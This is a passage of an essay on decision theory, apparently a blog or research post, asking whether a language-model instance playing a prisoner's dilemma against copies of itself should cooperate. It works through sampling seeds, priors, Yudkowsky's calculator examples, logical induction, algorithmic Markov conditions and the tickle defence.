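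|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/12 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Defect |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | Defect |

Ignorance of p makes the acts correlate, but it favours cooperation only to the extent that the instance thinks p is extreme and doesn't know in which direction. The result for the uniform prior may be surprising, because this prior puts half its credence on values between 0.25 and 0.75, where sampling largely decides what each copy does, even though it sounds like complete ignorance.

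In the last row, any other value strictly between 0 and 1 would also lead to defection. If the instance is certain that p is exactly 0 or 1, r is undefined, because one of its two options has zero credence and the theory cannot evaluate it.

Equivalently, an evidential agent should cooperate if it expects copies to disagree less than half as often as runs of independently chosen models. Two separately seeded runs of one model with output probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), while runs of two models drawn independently from the instance's credences disagree with probability 2m(1 − m). The rule follows because r is above 1/2 exactly when the average of p(1 − p) is below half of m(1 − m). In the two-model example, the disagreement rates are 18% for copies and 50% for independently chosen models, so the agent cooperates. Under a uniform prior they are 33% and 50%, so it defects.

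### Other payoffs and different prompts

For a general prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, N for mutual defection and L for cooperating against a defector, with T > R > N > L. The formulas for P(B | A) and P(B | not-A) are what we would get if the copy mirrored the instance with probability r and otherwise cooperated with probability m regardless of what the instance did. So

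- cooperating is worth rR + (1 − r)(mR + (1 − m)L)
- defecting is worth rN + (1 − r)(mT + (1 − m)N)

Subtracting the second from the first gives r(R − N) − (1 − r)g, where

g = m(T − R) + (1 − m)(N − L)

Here g is the advantage of defecting when the act carries no evidence about the copy, and R − N is the advantage of cooperating when the copy mirrors the act. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating if

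r / (1 − r) > g / (R − N)

The left side is the variance from uncertainty about p divided by the variance from sampling, and the post states its rule in terms of this ratio. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, both g and R − N equal 1, so the threshold for r is 1/2 again. Whatever the payoffs, complete certainty about p makes r equal 0 and leads to defection, while perfect mirroring makes r equal 1 and leads to cooperation.

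Some of the prompts used to train Kimi raise the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 10. Then g = 9m + (1 − m) = 1 + 8m, so the value r has to exceed now depends on the mean, m. It is 5/6 if m is 0.5 and about 0.89 if m is 0.9. The instance that cooperated in the two-model example would now defect, because defecting is worth 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 and cooperating is still worth 0.64.

If the copies have different prompts, the instance may expect to cooperate with probability m₁ and its copy with probability m₂. Let c be the covariance of the two acts, and let g₁ and g₂ be the values of g computed with m₁ and m₂. Then P(B | A) = m₂ + c/m₁ and P(B | not-A) = m₂ − c/(1 − m₁). The value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is

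−g₂ + c × ((R − L)/m₁ + (T − N)/(1 − m₁))

Writing c as m₁(1 − m₁) × c/(m₁(1 − m₁)) turns the second term into c/(m₁(1 − m₁)) multiplied by (1 − m₁)(R − L) + m₁(T − N). Because R − L = (R − N) + (N − L) and T − N = (T − R) + (R − N), that last sum equals R − N + g₁. The instance should therefore cooperate if

c / (m₁(1 − m₁)) > g₂ / (R − N + g₁)

The left side is still the amount by which the instance's act shifts its credence about its copy. In the earlier variant of the two-model example, the cooperative model cooperates with probability 0.9 on the formal prompt and 0.7 on the casual one, and the uncooperative model with probability 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose the instance has the formal prompt and knows that its copy has the casual one. If it cooperates, its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. If it defects, that credence is 0.34. The shift is only 0.32, so under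 the original payoffs the instance should defect, although it would cooperate with a copy that also had the formal prompt. The same formula covers an instance that has already written some of its reasoning, because that text is part of its input and differs from its copy's.

### Which prior an instance could justify

A uniform prior leads to defection and a sufficiently U-shaped one to cooperation, so an instance needs some reason for the credences it has. Having no information about the probability doesn't determine its choice, because the uniform distribution and Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, are both standard ways to represent that ignorance. With these payoffs, an instance defects under the uniform prior and is indifferent under the Jeffreys prior.

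Introspection may not help much in estimating one's own tendencies. The post suggests that readers try estimating how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors, and adds that anyone who then plays paper should raise their estimate a little. An instance makes the same inference from its own act.

A better basis would be evidence about how p is distributed across similar models and prompts. Greedy decoding under controlled conditions makes p either 0 or 1, so an instance that knew its decoder was greedy could justify the most extreme U-shaped prior without knowing anything else about itself. With sampling, the right prior depends on how reliably a model reaches the same conclusion from the same prompt. The post reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in all 100 samples when asked for the correct decision theory. On another question, Kimi, before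 its training, sided with causal over evidential decision theory in 118 of 997 samples, while most of the others reached the opposite conclusion. A model's choices in a game might be more or less consistent than its opinions about theories, but these results suggest that extreme values of p are common enough for the uniform prior to look too flat for some models.

An instance might also argue that its choice will follow from its reasoning, that its copies will reason in the same way, and that p must therefore be close to 0 or 1. This argument has some merit if nearly every run would find and accept the reasoning behind the instance's choice. But if small differences in sampled text can lead runs to different arguments, p may well be intermediate even though each run chooses by reasoning.

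Whatever the prior, records of earlier runs can quickly undo the case for cooperating. Suppose the instance has any prior symmetrical around 0.5, except one that is certain p is either 0 or 1, and sees the log of one earlier run that used the same model and prompt but had its own seed.

- If that run cooperated and the instance now defects, it has one example of each act. By symmetry its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.5, so defecting is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1. Cooperating is worth less than 1, because the copy might defect.
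- If that run defected and the instance now cooperates, its credence that the copy cooperates is again 0.5, so cooperating is worth 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Defecting is worth more than 0, because the copy might cooperate.

Under the original payoffs, the instance should defect in both cases. It should also defect under every other Beta prior, symmetrical or not, because each observed run adds 1 to a + b, which takes the sum above 1. In the two-model example, seeing one run cooperate lowers r from 0.64 to 0.39.

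If the prior is lopsided, observing one run can increase the instance's uncertainty about p. If the instance has credence 0.99 that p is 0.01 and credence 0.01 that p is 1, one cooperative run leaves the two possibilities almost equally likely, and its own act then becomes nearly decisive evidence about its copy's act. But as the number of observed runs grows, any reasonable prior narrows around the true p, and r approaches zero if p is strictly between 0 and 1. A commenter under *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* similarly argues that an evidential agent that has heard the polls before an election doesn't vote, because the polls screen off most of the evidence that its own vote would have provided.

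### What a shared seed changes

Copies that share weights, prompt, seed and runtime conditions always act alike. If an instance doesn't know what the seed will lead to, its credence that its copy cooperates is 1 conditional on its own cooperation and 0 conditional on its own defection. The correlation is 1 whatever the instance believes about p. Even an instance that knows p is 0.7 should cooperate according to evidential decision theory, since cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0. De Finetti's theorem still applies to a series of runs with the same unknown seed, but the hidden value is now whether this seed leads to cooperation, and p is only the instance's credence that it does.

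An instance may not know whether the operator used one seed or two. Let k be its credence that the seeds are the same. Its credence that both copies cooperate is m if they are and m² + v if they are not, so the covariance is km(1 − m) + (1 − k)v. Dividing by m(1 − m) gives a correlation of

k + (1 − k)r

With the original payoffs, this has to exceed 1/2. An instance that knows p exactly should cooperate if it thinks a shared seed is more likely than not. Under a uniform prior, r is 1/3, and a credence above 1/4 in a shared seed is enough. Under a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the two options are tied if the seeds are certainly different, so any credence above zero in a shared seed favours cooperating.

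If the prompts differ, a shared seed can lead evidential decision theory to recommend different acts to the two copies. In the earlier case, both copies draw the same u, and the first cooperates if u is below 0.9 and the second if u is below 0.7. Assume both know everything except u. If the first cooperates, the second cooperates with probability 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. If the first defects, u is at least 0.9, so the second certainly defects. The first copy's expected payoff is about 0.56 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it should cooperate. If the second cooperates, u is below 0.7, so the first certainly cooperates. If the second defects, the first still cooperates with probability 0.2 / 0.3, or about 0.67. The second copy's expected payoff is 1 from cooperating and about 1.33 from defecting, so it should defect.

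## Knowing the weights without having computed the output

If an instance knows the value of p, and that value is strictly between 0 and 1, evidential decision theory gives it no reason to cooperate with a separately seeded copy. But an instance that has read its own weights might still be far from knowing p, because the weights and prompt are only the inputs to the computation that determines it.

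Suppose the operator gives the instance a file with every weight, the full prompt, the seed and the runtime conditions. The file contains everything that affects the output, but somebody has to run the network to find out what the output is. A typical network with 8 billion weights uses nearly all of them for every token, so predicting one token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. If the instance wrote these out in its own text, at ten tokens each, it would have to write 80 billion tokens to predict one. A tool that runs the network would be much quicker, but the instance wouldn't know the output until it used the tool. Finding p takes longer, because p is an average over all seeds.

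*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons why we might not know what a computer will output even though we know its algorithm. We may not have seen the coin toss that set its input, or we may know the input but not have worked out the output, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking harder can resolve only the second kind of uncertainty. This is logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. An ideal Bayesian has none, because it already knows every consequence of what it believes.

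In the earlier coin-toss example, the instance was uncertain about an event it hadn't seen. The file removes that uncertainty and leaves logical uncertainty. Suppose the instance now predicts the outputs of two other copies that run on the weights in the file. (We leave aside the further difficulty that arises if one of the outputs is its own decision.) If the copies share all their inputs, the instance may have a credence of 0.5 that each cooperates, but its credence that both cooperate is also 0.5, because it knows they'll do the same thing.

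With separate seeds, the outputs come from two different computations, but the instance's credences about them can still be correlated. Suppose it knows that the file holds either the cooperative model (p = 0.9) or the uncooperative one (p = 0.1), but can't tell which by looking at billions of numbers. Its credences are then the same as before it had the weights, so learning that one copy cooperated still raises its credence that the other did from 0.5 to 0.82. The formulas for r also still apply, because they depend only on its credences about p, not on why it is uncertain. If the instance sees no pattern in how seeds lead to outputs, telling it p removes the correlation. Being told p can therefore screen off one output from the other in its credences when having the weights does not.

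### The two calculators

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a simpler example to argue that standard causal graphs cannot represent such credences. One calculator is on Mars and another is on Venus, and both are about to compute 123 × 456. You know the exact initial state of each. By the causal Markov condition, your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. Yet if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you'll conclude that the one on Venus does too, even before light could travel between them.

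Yudkowsky (2010) gives the full argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The calculators are now in Mongolia and on Neptune, and at 5 p.m. on Tuesday each will display the product of 678 and 987. Before then, you inspect both machines transistor by transistor and confirm that they will carry out this multiplication. You don't do the multiplication, but somebody tells you that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, so you have a credence of 0.5 in each. If your inspection screened off the two displays from each other, your credence that both will show 669186 would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But it is 0.5, because you are sure that they will agree.

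Yudkowsky describes four gambles to show that people's choices reflect this. He expects you to pay the stated price for all but the third. The last two columns, which we can work out from the payoffs, give each gamble's value to someone who multiplies the two credences and to someone who is sure the displays will match.

| Gamble | Price | Value if the credences multiply | Value if the displays must match |
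|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $25.00 | $0.00 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2.00 | $1.58 | $2.10 |

Somebody whose credences multiplied would pay $20 for the third gamble, which can't win. They would also sell the fourth, which can't lose, for $1.60 and then have to pay out $2.10. They would lose money on both deals whichever number is right.

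Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll written down in a sealed envelope is fixed too, and people still bet on it. He also tossed a coin to decide which of the two numbers to print first, and asks whether these statisticians would at least allow a 50% probability that the first one is right. His main reply is that a decision theory needs a number to put into the expected utility formula, and a person who has to bet on the product will act as if they had one.

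### Dice in sealed envelopes

Yudkowsky contrasts the calculators with a case in which inspection does screen off the two outcomes from each other. He rolls a die, writes the result on paper, and sends one sealed copy to Mongolia and another to Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope.

The two sums are not independent, because both envelopes contain the same number. The chance that the sum on Neptune is 4 is 1/12, but if the sum in Mongolia turns out to be 10, the number in the envelopes must be at least 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. A graph that showed only the two local dice and the two sums would wrongly make the sums independent, because it would treat the unknown contents of each envelope as a separate background influence. Adding the first die roll to the graph as a common cause of both sums corrects this.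 If you open an envelope and find a 5, the sum on Neptune is equally likely to be any number from 6 to 11, whatever the sum in Mongolia is.

This example closely resembles two copies with separate seeds. The envelope corresponds to the weights and prompt, and each local die to a seed. But you can't read p directly from a file of weights. It is as if the envelope contained an unsolved problem, such as finding the remainder when 678 × 987 is divided by 11. Until you worked out the remainder, a high sum in Mongolia would still lead you to expect a higher sum on Neptune, even though you had read everything in the envelope.

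Yudkowsky contrasts dice with computations. He argues that inspecting all the physical conditions before a roll screens off uncertainty about dice, because no outside event could then tell you more about how your die will land. This seems to depend on how people roll the dice. Suppose two machines throw identical dice in exactly the same way, and physics determines how they land but you can't do the calculation. After inspecting everything, you'd still expect both dice to show the same face, so seeing one would tell you about the other. Two calculators about to multiply unrelated pairs of numbers would behave like ordinary dice, since seeing one product would tell you nothing about the other. The outputs are correlated when one unknown result fixes both. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* raises the same difficulty in general terms. If the universe is deterministic,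 all uncertainty might be uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, and it is then unclear which causes to treat as chancy in a graph.

### A node for the unknown result

Yudkowsky accounts for the remaining correlation by adding a variable to the graph for the unknown result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The graph already contains the factory that built both calculators, which explains why they are alike. But once you have inspected the machines, you learn nothing more about the displays from the factory, so it can't explain why they are still correlated. You never observe the new variable directly, but you can learn its value from anything that computes the same product, such as a pocket calculator, and you then know what both displays will show.

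You can also work out which candidate is right with your own arithmetic. The factors' last digits are 8 and 7, and 8 × 7 = 56, so the product must end in 6, and only 669186 does. This raises your credence that each display shows 669186 from 0.5 to 1 without any new observation of either machine.

The same variable explains how people reason about unreliable machines. In the 2009 post, two calculators show 56,088 for 123 × 456 and a third shows 56,086. Most of us would guess that 56,088 is right and that the third machine made an error. To put numbers on this, suppose that these are the only two candidates, that both seem equally likely at first, and that each machine independently has a 90% chance of being right. The odds for 56,088 are then

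(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) : (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9 : 1

Your credence that a fourth machine will show 56,088 should be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If you knew the true product, the first three displays would give you no further evidence about the fourth. Copies of a model that use greedy decoding and run in separate batches are similar to these machines. The output that exact arithmetic would give corresponds to the true product, and rounding corresponds to the machines' errors.

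Yudkowsky says that our uncertainty about a computation behaves like a cause, because it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off. He denies that drawing an arrow from a product to a display means that numbers physically act on objects, and says he only wants a graph that predicts well.

He also distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its output depends on the number we multiply. "678 × 987" is a computation, with a single result. In these terms, a set of weights is an algorithm, and it becomes a computation only when we add the prompt, the seed and the runtime conditions. Two copies that share all of these need only one node. If their prompts or seeds differ, they need two nodes, and we must specify how strongly the two results are related.

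Yudkowsky accepts that a logically omniscient agent would need none of these nodes. It would never be uncertain about the result of a calculation, so once it knew the complete initial state of one calculator, it could learn nothing more about the display from events elsewhere. He regards probabilities for the results of computations as a way to cope with not being omniscient. The disagreement is therefore about whether the Markov condition is supposed to describe a logically omniscient reasoner or a limited one.

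### Whether a bounded reasoner refutes the condition

A defender of the Markov condition can say that the calculators are not a counterexample, because the condition is about chances or coherent credences. The chance that an inspected, working calculator shows 669186 is 1, so the condition holds trivially, as it did for copies with a known seed.

Screening off holds for coherent credences too. By the laws of probability, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because anything implies a mathematical truth. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The complete description of a calculator likewise implies what it will show, so a coherent reasoner who knows the description has a credence of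 1 that it will show 669186. Your credence of 0.5 breaks the laws of probability, so it can't be a counterexample to a theorem about coherent credences.

This reply is right about the condition, but an instance can't make much use of it. An instance's expected values depend on the credences it actually has, and it can't make those credences coherent by deciding to. If it multiplied its credences about the two displays because the condition would let an ideal reasoner do so, it would pay $20 for a gamble it cannot win.

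Betting arguments support the defender less clearly than they might seem to. They usually show that incoherent credences expose a person to certain loss, and your credence of 0.5 exposes you because anybody who has done the multiplication can sell you, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is 669168. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the philosopher Ellery Eells objected that the classical argument is too strong, because a bookie needs only one logical fact that the other person doesn't know. But to exploit somebody who multiplies the two credences, a bookie needs to know only that the two machines are carrying out the same multiplication, which the person betting also knows. It is reasonable to ask a bounded reasoner to avoid losing to a bookie who relies only on what they both know, but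 not to avoid every loss to one who knows more logical facts.

### The result as an unknown parameter

A second reply accepts that the credences correlate but denies that they call for a new kind of cause. Bayesian networks often include unknown parameters, such as the bias of the coin in de Finetti's theorem, and we can treat the product in the same way. Let θ be its unknown value, with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and let each display show θ. Then

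- P(both show 669186) = P(θ = 669186) = 0.5
- P(both show 669186 | θ = 669186) = 1 = 1 × 1

The displays correlate as long as θ is unknown, and θ screens them off from each other. Adding θ to the graph is the same repair as in the dice example, where one shared variable replaced two background influences that weren't really separate. The correlation doesn't conflict with the Markov condition, because the graph without θ left out a source of uncertainty that affects both displays.

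This reply is mostly consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he doesn't claim that his node is a physical cause. Both views lead to the same credences and bets. They differ on whether an agent may choose as if it were setting θ, as functional decision theory requires. A statistician who treats θ as an ordinary parameter wouldn't assume that anyone can choose this way.

The bias of a coin can vary independently of anything else we've observed, but θ can't, because the inspected calculators already fix the product. The network therefore assigns a credence of 0.5 to an impossible combination of facts, in which the calculators multiply 678 by 987 correctly and get 669168. Yudkowsky accepts this and speaks of uncertainty over "impossible possible worlds". It does no harm so long as the reasoner treats its calculations as observations of θ. But the network can't supply the initial credences about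 θ or determine how they should change partway through a long calculation. For a coin we can take these from experience with coins, while an instance with a file of weights would have to take them from what it knows about similar models.

### When computing time doesn't count

The third reply drops credences and measures information by the length of computer programs. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, wanted to infer causes from single objects, such as two similar texts, for which there are no repeated trials. They use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | z) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives z as input. Given z, the information that x and y share is

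I(x : y | z) = K(x | z) + K(y | z) − K(x, y | z)

This is how much shorter a joint description of x and y is than two separate ones. Equations of this kind hold only up to a constant that doesn't depend on the strings.

The algorithmic Markov condition replaces probabilistic dependence in the causal Markov condition with shared information. It requires that a string shares no information with the strings it doesn't affect, given the shortest description of its direct causes. Janzing and Schölkopf prove that the condition holds if a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an extra input, and if the extra inputs share no information with one another.

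For two copies with identical inputs z, and hence the same output y, we can check the condition directly.

1. One fixed program can run any network on any inputs, so it prints y when it receives z. Let c be its length. Then K(y | z) is at most c.
2. K(y, y | z) can't be negative, so I(y : y | z) is at most 2c.
3. The length c doesn't depend on the weights, the prompt or the output, so the shared information counts as zero.

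On this measure the full inputs screen off the outputs even for somebody who has never run the network, because the measure doesn't count how long a program takes. The same is true of the calculators, whose initial states contain everything needed to print the product. In a related example from Janzing and Schölkopf, two people are each asked to write down a string of 1,000 binary digits, and both write the start of π in binary. A very short program prints that string, so the two strings share almost no information, and we need no common cause, such as an earlier agreement, to explain the match.

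When we don't know the weights, Janzing and Schölkopf's algorithmic approach has an advantage over one based on probabilities. Suppose two copies using greedy decoding write the same long, complicated text. That text may have probability 1 and every other text probability 0, and two certain outcomes count as statistically independent. Janzing and Schölkopf would still infer a link between the copies, because two identical complex strings need an explanation. They also warn that their algorithmic Markov condition fails if the same complicated rule produces two strings and the graph doesn't show what the rules have in common. The weights must therefore be a node in the graph. If we hid them inside the arrows from prompt to output, the copies would look like unconnected mechanisms that happened to work alike.

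However, the measure is too coarse for a single choice. A choice between cooperating and defecting carries at most one bit, which is less than the constants omitted from these equations. The measure suits long outputs better. With a 64-bit seed, for example, a text of any length adds at most about 64 bits to the information in the weights, prompt and runtime conditions, even if the text looks random.

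The instance's problem returns if we limit the running time. Let K' be complexity when programs must finish within a time limit too short to run the network, and suppose there's no shortcut. Then K'(y | z) may be nearly as large as the length of y, because a program that can't compute y in time has to contain it. But if the program also receives the other copy's output, it only needs to copy it, so K'(y | z, y) is close to zero. The other copy's output is then informative even given all the inputs, as it was with the calculators. The third reply thus depends on ignoring computing time, which an instance cannot do. Janzing and Schölkopf leave a theory of causation with limited resources for future work. They point out that the mathematics is harder because the information x gives about y need no longer equal the information y gives about x.

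A reasoner with limited computing power can also miss a dependence. Janzing and Schölkopf consider a text and its encrypted version. If the encryption is good, nobody without the key can find an efficient test that connects the two, even though one was made from the other. Such a reasoner will therefore treat them as unrelated, while one with unlimited time could find the key and see the connection.

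*Causal Markov condition for submodular information measures* (Steudel, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2010) extends the causal Markov condition to other measures of information, including some that a computer can calculate, such as the length of a text after ordinary file compression. It shows that the condition is justified if the causal mechanisms suit the measure. A neural network probably doesn't suit file compression in this sense, because a compression program couldn't use the weights to shorten the output even if it had them.

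### Logical induction

None of the three replies specifies what credences an instance should have about an output it hasn't computed. Yudkowsky doesn't specify them either, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being. Logical induction, a theory Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016, is an attempt to specify them.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence such as "this program outputs 0" pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5. Each day, traders see the prices and decide what to buy and sell, while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in time polynomial in the number of days can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This is weaker than the classical betting requirement,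 because traders have only limited computing power for finding the reasoner's mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable process can meet this weaker requirement.

We can apply the criterion to an endless series of pairs of copies, where both copies in a pair share all their inputs. A short proof shows that their outputs are equal, but computing those outputs takes a long time. Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 that each copy cooperates and treats the two as independent, so it prices a share in "the first cooperates and the second defects" at 25 cents. A trader who sells one such share for every pair gains 25 cents each time and never has to pay out, so the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices can't allow this, so it must learn to price these shares near zero, long before it has computed the outputs. Meanwhile, it may keep the price of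 a share in "this copy cooperates" near 50 cents for each copy, if nothing it can compute quickly predicts the outputs.

If the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give a credence of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7. Similarly, if a known model cooperates on nine seeds in ten, with no pattern that an efficient algorithm could find, a logical inductor should come to give a credence of about 90% to cooperation on each new seed. Its credence that two copies both cooperate should be about 81% if their seeds differ and about 90% if they share a seed. These match the chances we found when weights and prompt were fixed, but here they are the credences of a reasoner that has the weights and seeds.

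Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's prices converge and that, in the limit, they obey the laws of probability. Once the background process has computed the outputs of a particular pair of copies, the price of each output approaches 0 or 1, and neither output carries any further information about the other. The reasoner's credences about the pair are correlated at first, but eventually match those of a logically omniscient reasoner.

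An instance that has to make one choice soon can't rely on much of this, because the guarantees are about the long run. A reasoner can satisfy the criterion while assigning a badly wrong probability to any particular sentence today. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, doesn't decide what to think about, and is impractical. *Embedded Agency* calls it an early attempt.

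Knowing the weights also doesn't supply a causal graph. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* lists as an open problem how to tell when two nodes represent the same or similar calculations, and what conditional probabilities to give them. The problem is easy for two calculators doing the same multiplication, and for two copies with identical inputs. If the prompts differ only in the date, the outputs come from different computations, and an instance that has the weights but can't run the network has no proof that the outputs will agree. It would have to estimate how often they agree from records of similar pairs.

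## Introspection as a substitute for knowing the weights

An instance that can't run its own network gains little from a file of its weights, but it may not need the file. Weights influence an answer through earlier events in the same run. If the instance can observe those events before it answers, it may already have learned everything about its copy that it could infer from its answer. Philosophers developed the tickle defence, an argument of this kind, in the early 1980s for people whose choices are symptoms of something they can't control.

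### A gene, a craving and an illness

Suppose that a gene causes both lung cancer and a craving for cigarettes, and that smoking itself does no harm. Khan (2023) introduces the argument with a case like this in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, even if they would enjoy it, because smoking is a sign of the gene. Causal decision theory doesn't imply this, since abstaining wouldn't remove the gene.

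In a numerical example, half of all people have the gene. It gives 90% of carriers the craving, which 10% of non-carriers also have. People with the craving smoke with probability 0.8, and people without it with probability 0.2. Carriers fall ill with probability 0.6, and non-carriers with probability 0.1.

Among carriers, the proportion who smoke is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and among non-carriers it is 0.26. Half of all people are carriers, so 74% of smokers have the gene, compared with 26% of non-smokers. An agent who knows only these figures has a credence of 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.47 that she will fall ill if she smokes, and 0.23 if she doesn't.

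Suppose she notices that she has the craving. Among people with the craving, 90% carry the gene whether or not they smoke, so her credence that she will fall ill is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 either way. The craving is evidence that she will fall ill, but smoking is no further evidence, so even an evidential agent may as well smoke.

A tickle is a sign of this kind. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) has an example that fits the name, based on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. If the agent's little finger tickled exactly when the money was there, he would know from the tickle whether it was there, and his choice would give him no further evidence about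 it.

### Eells's argument

Most hidden causes don't announce themselves with a tickle. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a rational agent nevertheless always has a substitute, because she can know her own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a full description of these a metatickle. Let C be the gene, A the act of smoking, S the illness and T the metatickle. Khan sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

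1. The gene influences the act only by giving the agent certain beliefs and desires. Once these are fixed, it makes no difference to the probability that she smokes: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. She knows her beliefs and desires, so her credence in T is 1. For her, therefore, P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Independence works in both directions, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A), and smoking tells her nothing about whether she has the gene.
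4. Smoking and the illness are linked only through the gene, so P(S | A) = P(S | not-A).

Her expected values are now the same under evidential and causal decision theory, and under both she should smoke if she enjoys it, even if she doesn't know whether she has the gene.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the common cause is whatever made the two prisoners alike. If it works only through their beliefs and desires, a prisoner who knows her own can infer a good deal about her partner's. After that, her choice gives her no further evidence about her partner, and evidential decision theory recommends defecting. The earlier instance that learned its p defected for much the same reason, but Eells's prisoner doesn't need to know how likely people like her are to cooperate.

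The argument relies heavily on the claim that the cause works only through beliefs and desires. Khan notes that Eells also had the agent assume that the cause does not significantly influence the rule that turns her beliefs and desires into a choice. That assumption may be reasonable for a gene that makes people want cigarettes. It is harder to accept for a neural network's weights, because they determine how an instance reasons as well as what it favours.

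### When choices and acts come apart

Eells's 1982 defence of evidential decision theory assumed that the common cause screens off its effects from each other in the way Reichenbach described. Eells and Sober (1986), in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, defend the theory without this assumption. They still need an assumption about slips, in which an agent chooses one act but performs another, because a metatickle explains the choice but may not explain the slip.

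Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses Bas van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner thinks she might slip, choosing to defect but ending up cooperating, or the reverse, and that her partner tends to slip when she does. Knowing her beliefs and desires can't remove this correlation, because they don't cause the slips. If she has chosen to defect but learns that she will cooperate after all, she should expect her partner to cooperate too, so evidential decision theory still favours cooperating.

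The same example undermined a related proposal by Richard Jeffrey, who had developed evidential decision theory. He suggested that an agent should make only ratifiable choices, meaning those that would still look best to her once she was sure she had made them. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, works through the proposal with prison terms of four years each if both prisoners confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Without correlated slips, a prisoner who is sure she has chosen to confess learns nothing more about her partner by carrying out that choice, so confessing remains best. But if slips are correlated, she would expect about four years if she confessed as planned and about one if she slipped into silence, so only silence is ratifiable. Jeffrey still thought she should confess, so he gave up the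 proposal.

Eells and Sober assume that the direction of a slip is random with respect to the outcome the agent cares about. In passages that Armendt quotes, they defend this by saying that an agent who expects her act to match the outcome, however she deliberates, isn't in a situation that calls for rational decision. Armendt accepts this for extreme cases, but points out that slips can be correlated without making deliberation pointless. If a prisoner slips once in a hundred times, and always when her partner does, her deliberation still determines what she does the other ninety-nine times. I think Armendt is right, and that a theory of choice should still give her guidance.

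Sobel accepts that van Fraassen's case is possible but finds it implausible. A stroke or a truth drug might stop a prisoner from carrying out her choice, but it is hard to see why this would happen to both prisoners or neither. Such a case is ordinary for copies that share a seed. If an unlikely random draw gives one copy an answer that contradicts its reasoning, the other gets the same draw and answer.

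### Provisional choices as further evidence

David Lewis, a philosopher who helped develop causal decision theory, accepted in 1981 that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are until they act.

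Huttegger replies that every theory of rational choice requires a lot of its users. Causal decision theory, for example, requires them to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships. Huttegger argues that we should compare the best versions of both theories to learn which is the better guide. This is a fair way to compare theories, but it doesn't help an instance that has to choose with whatever self-knowledge it has, so Lewis's objection still applies to that instance.

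An agent might gain self-knowledge by deliberating. In Eells's iterated version of the defence, as Sobel describes it, the agent calculates the value of each act, leans towards one, and treats that leaning as new evidence about herself. She then recalculates, repeating the process until nothing changes. Eells claimed that her acts would then be independent, in her credences, of everything she believes they don't affect.

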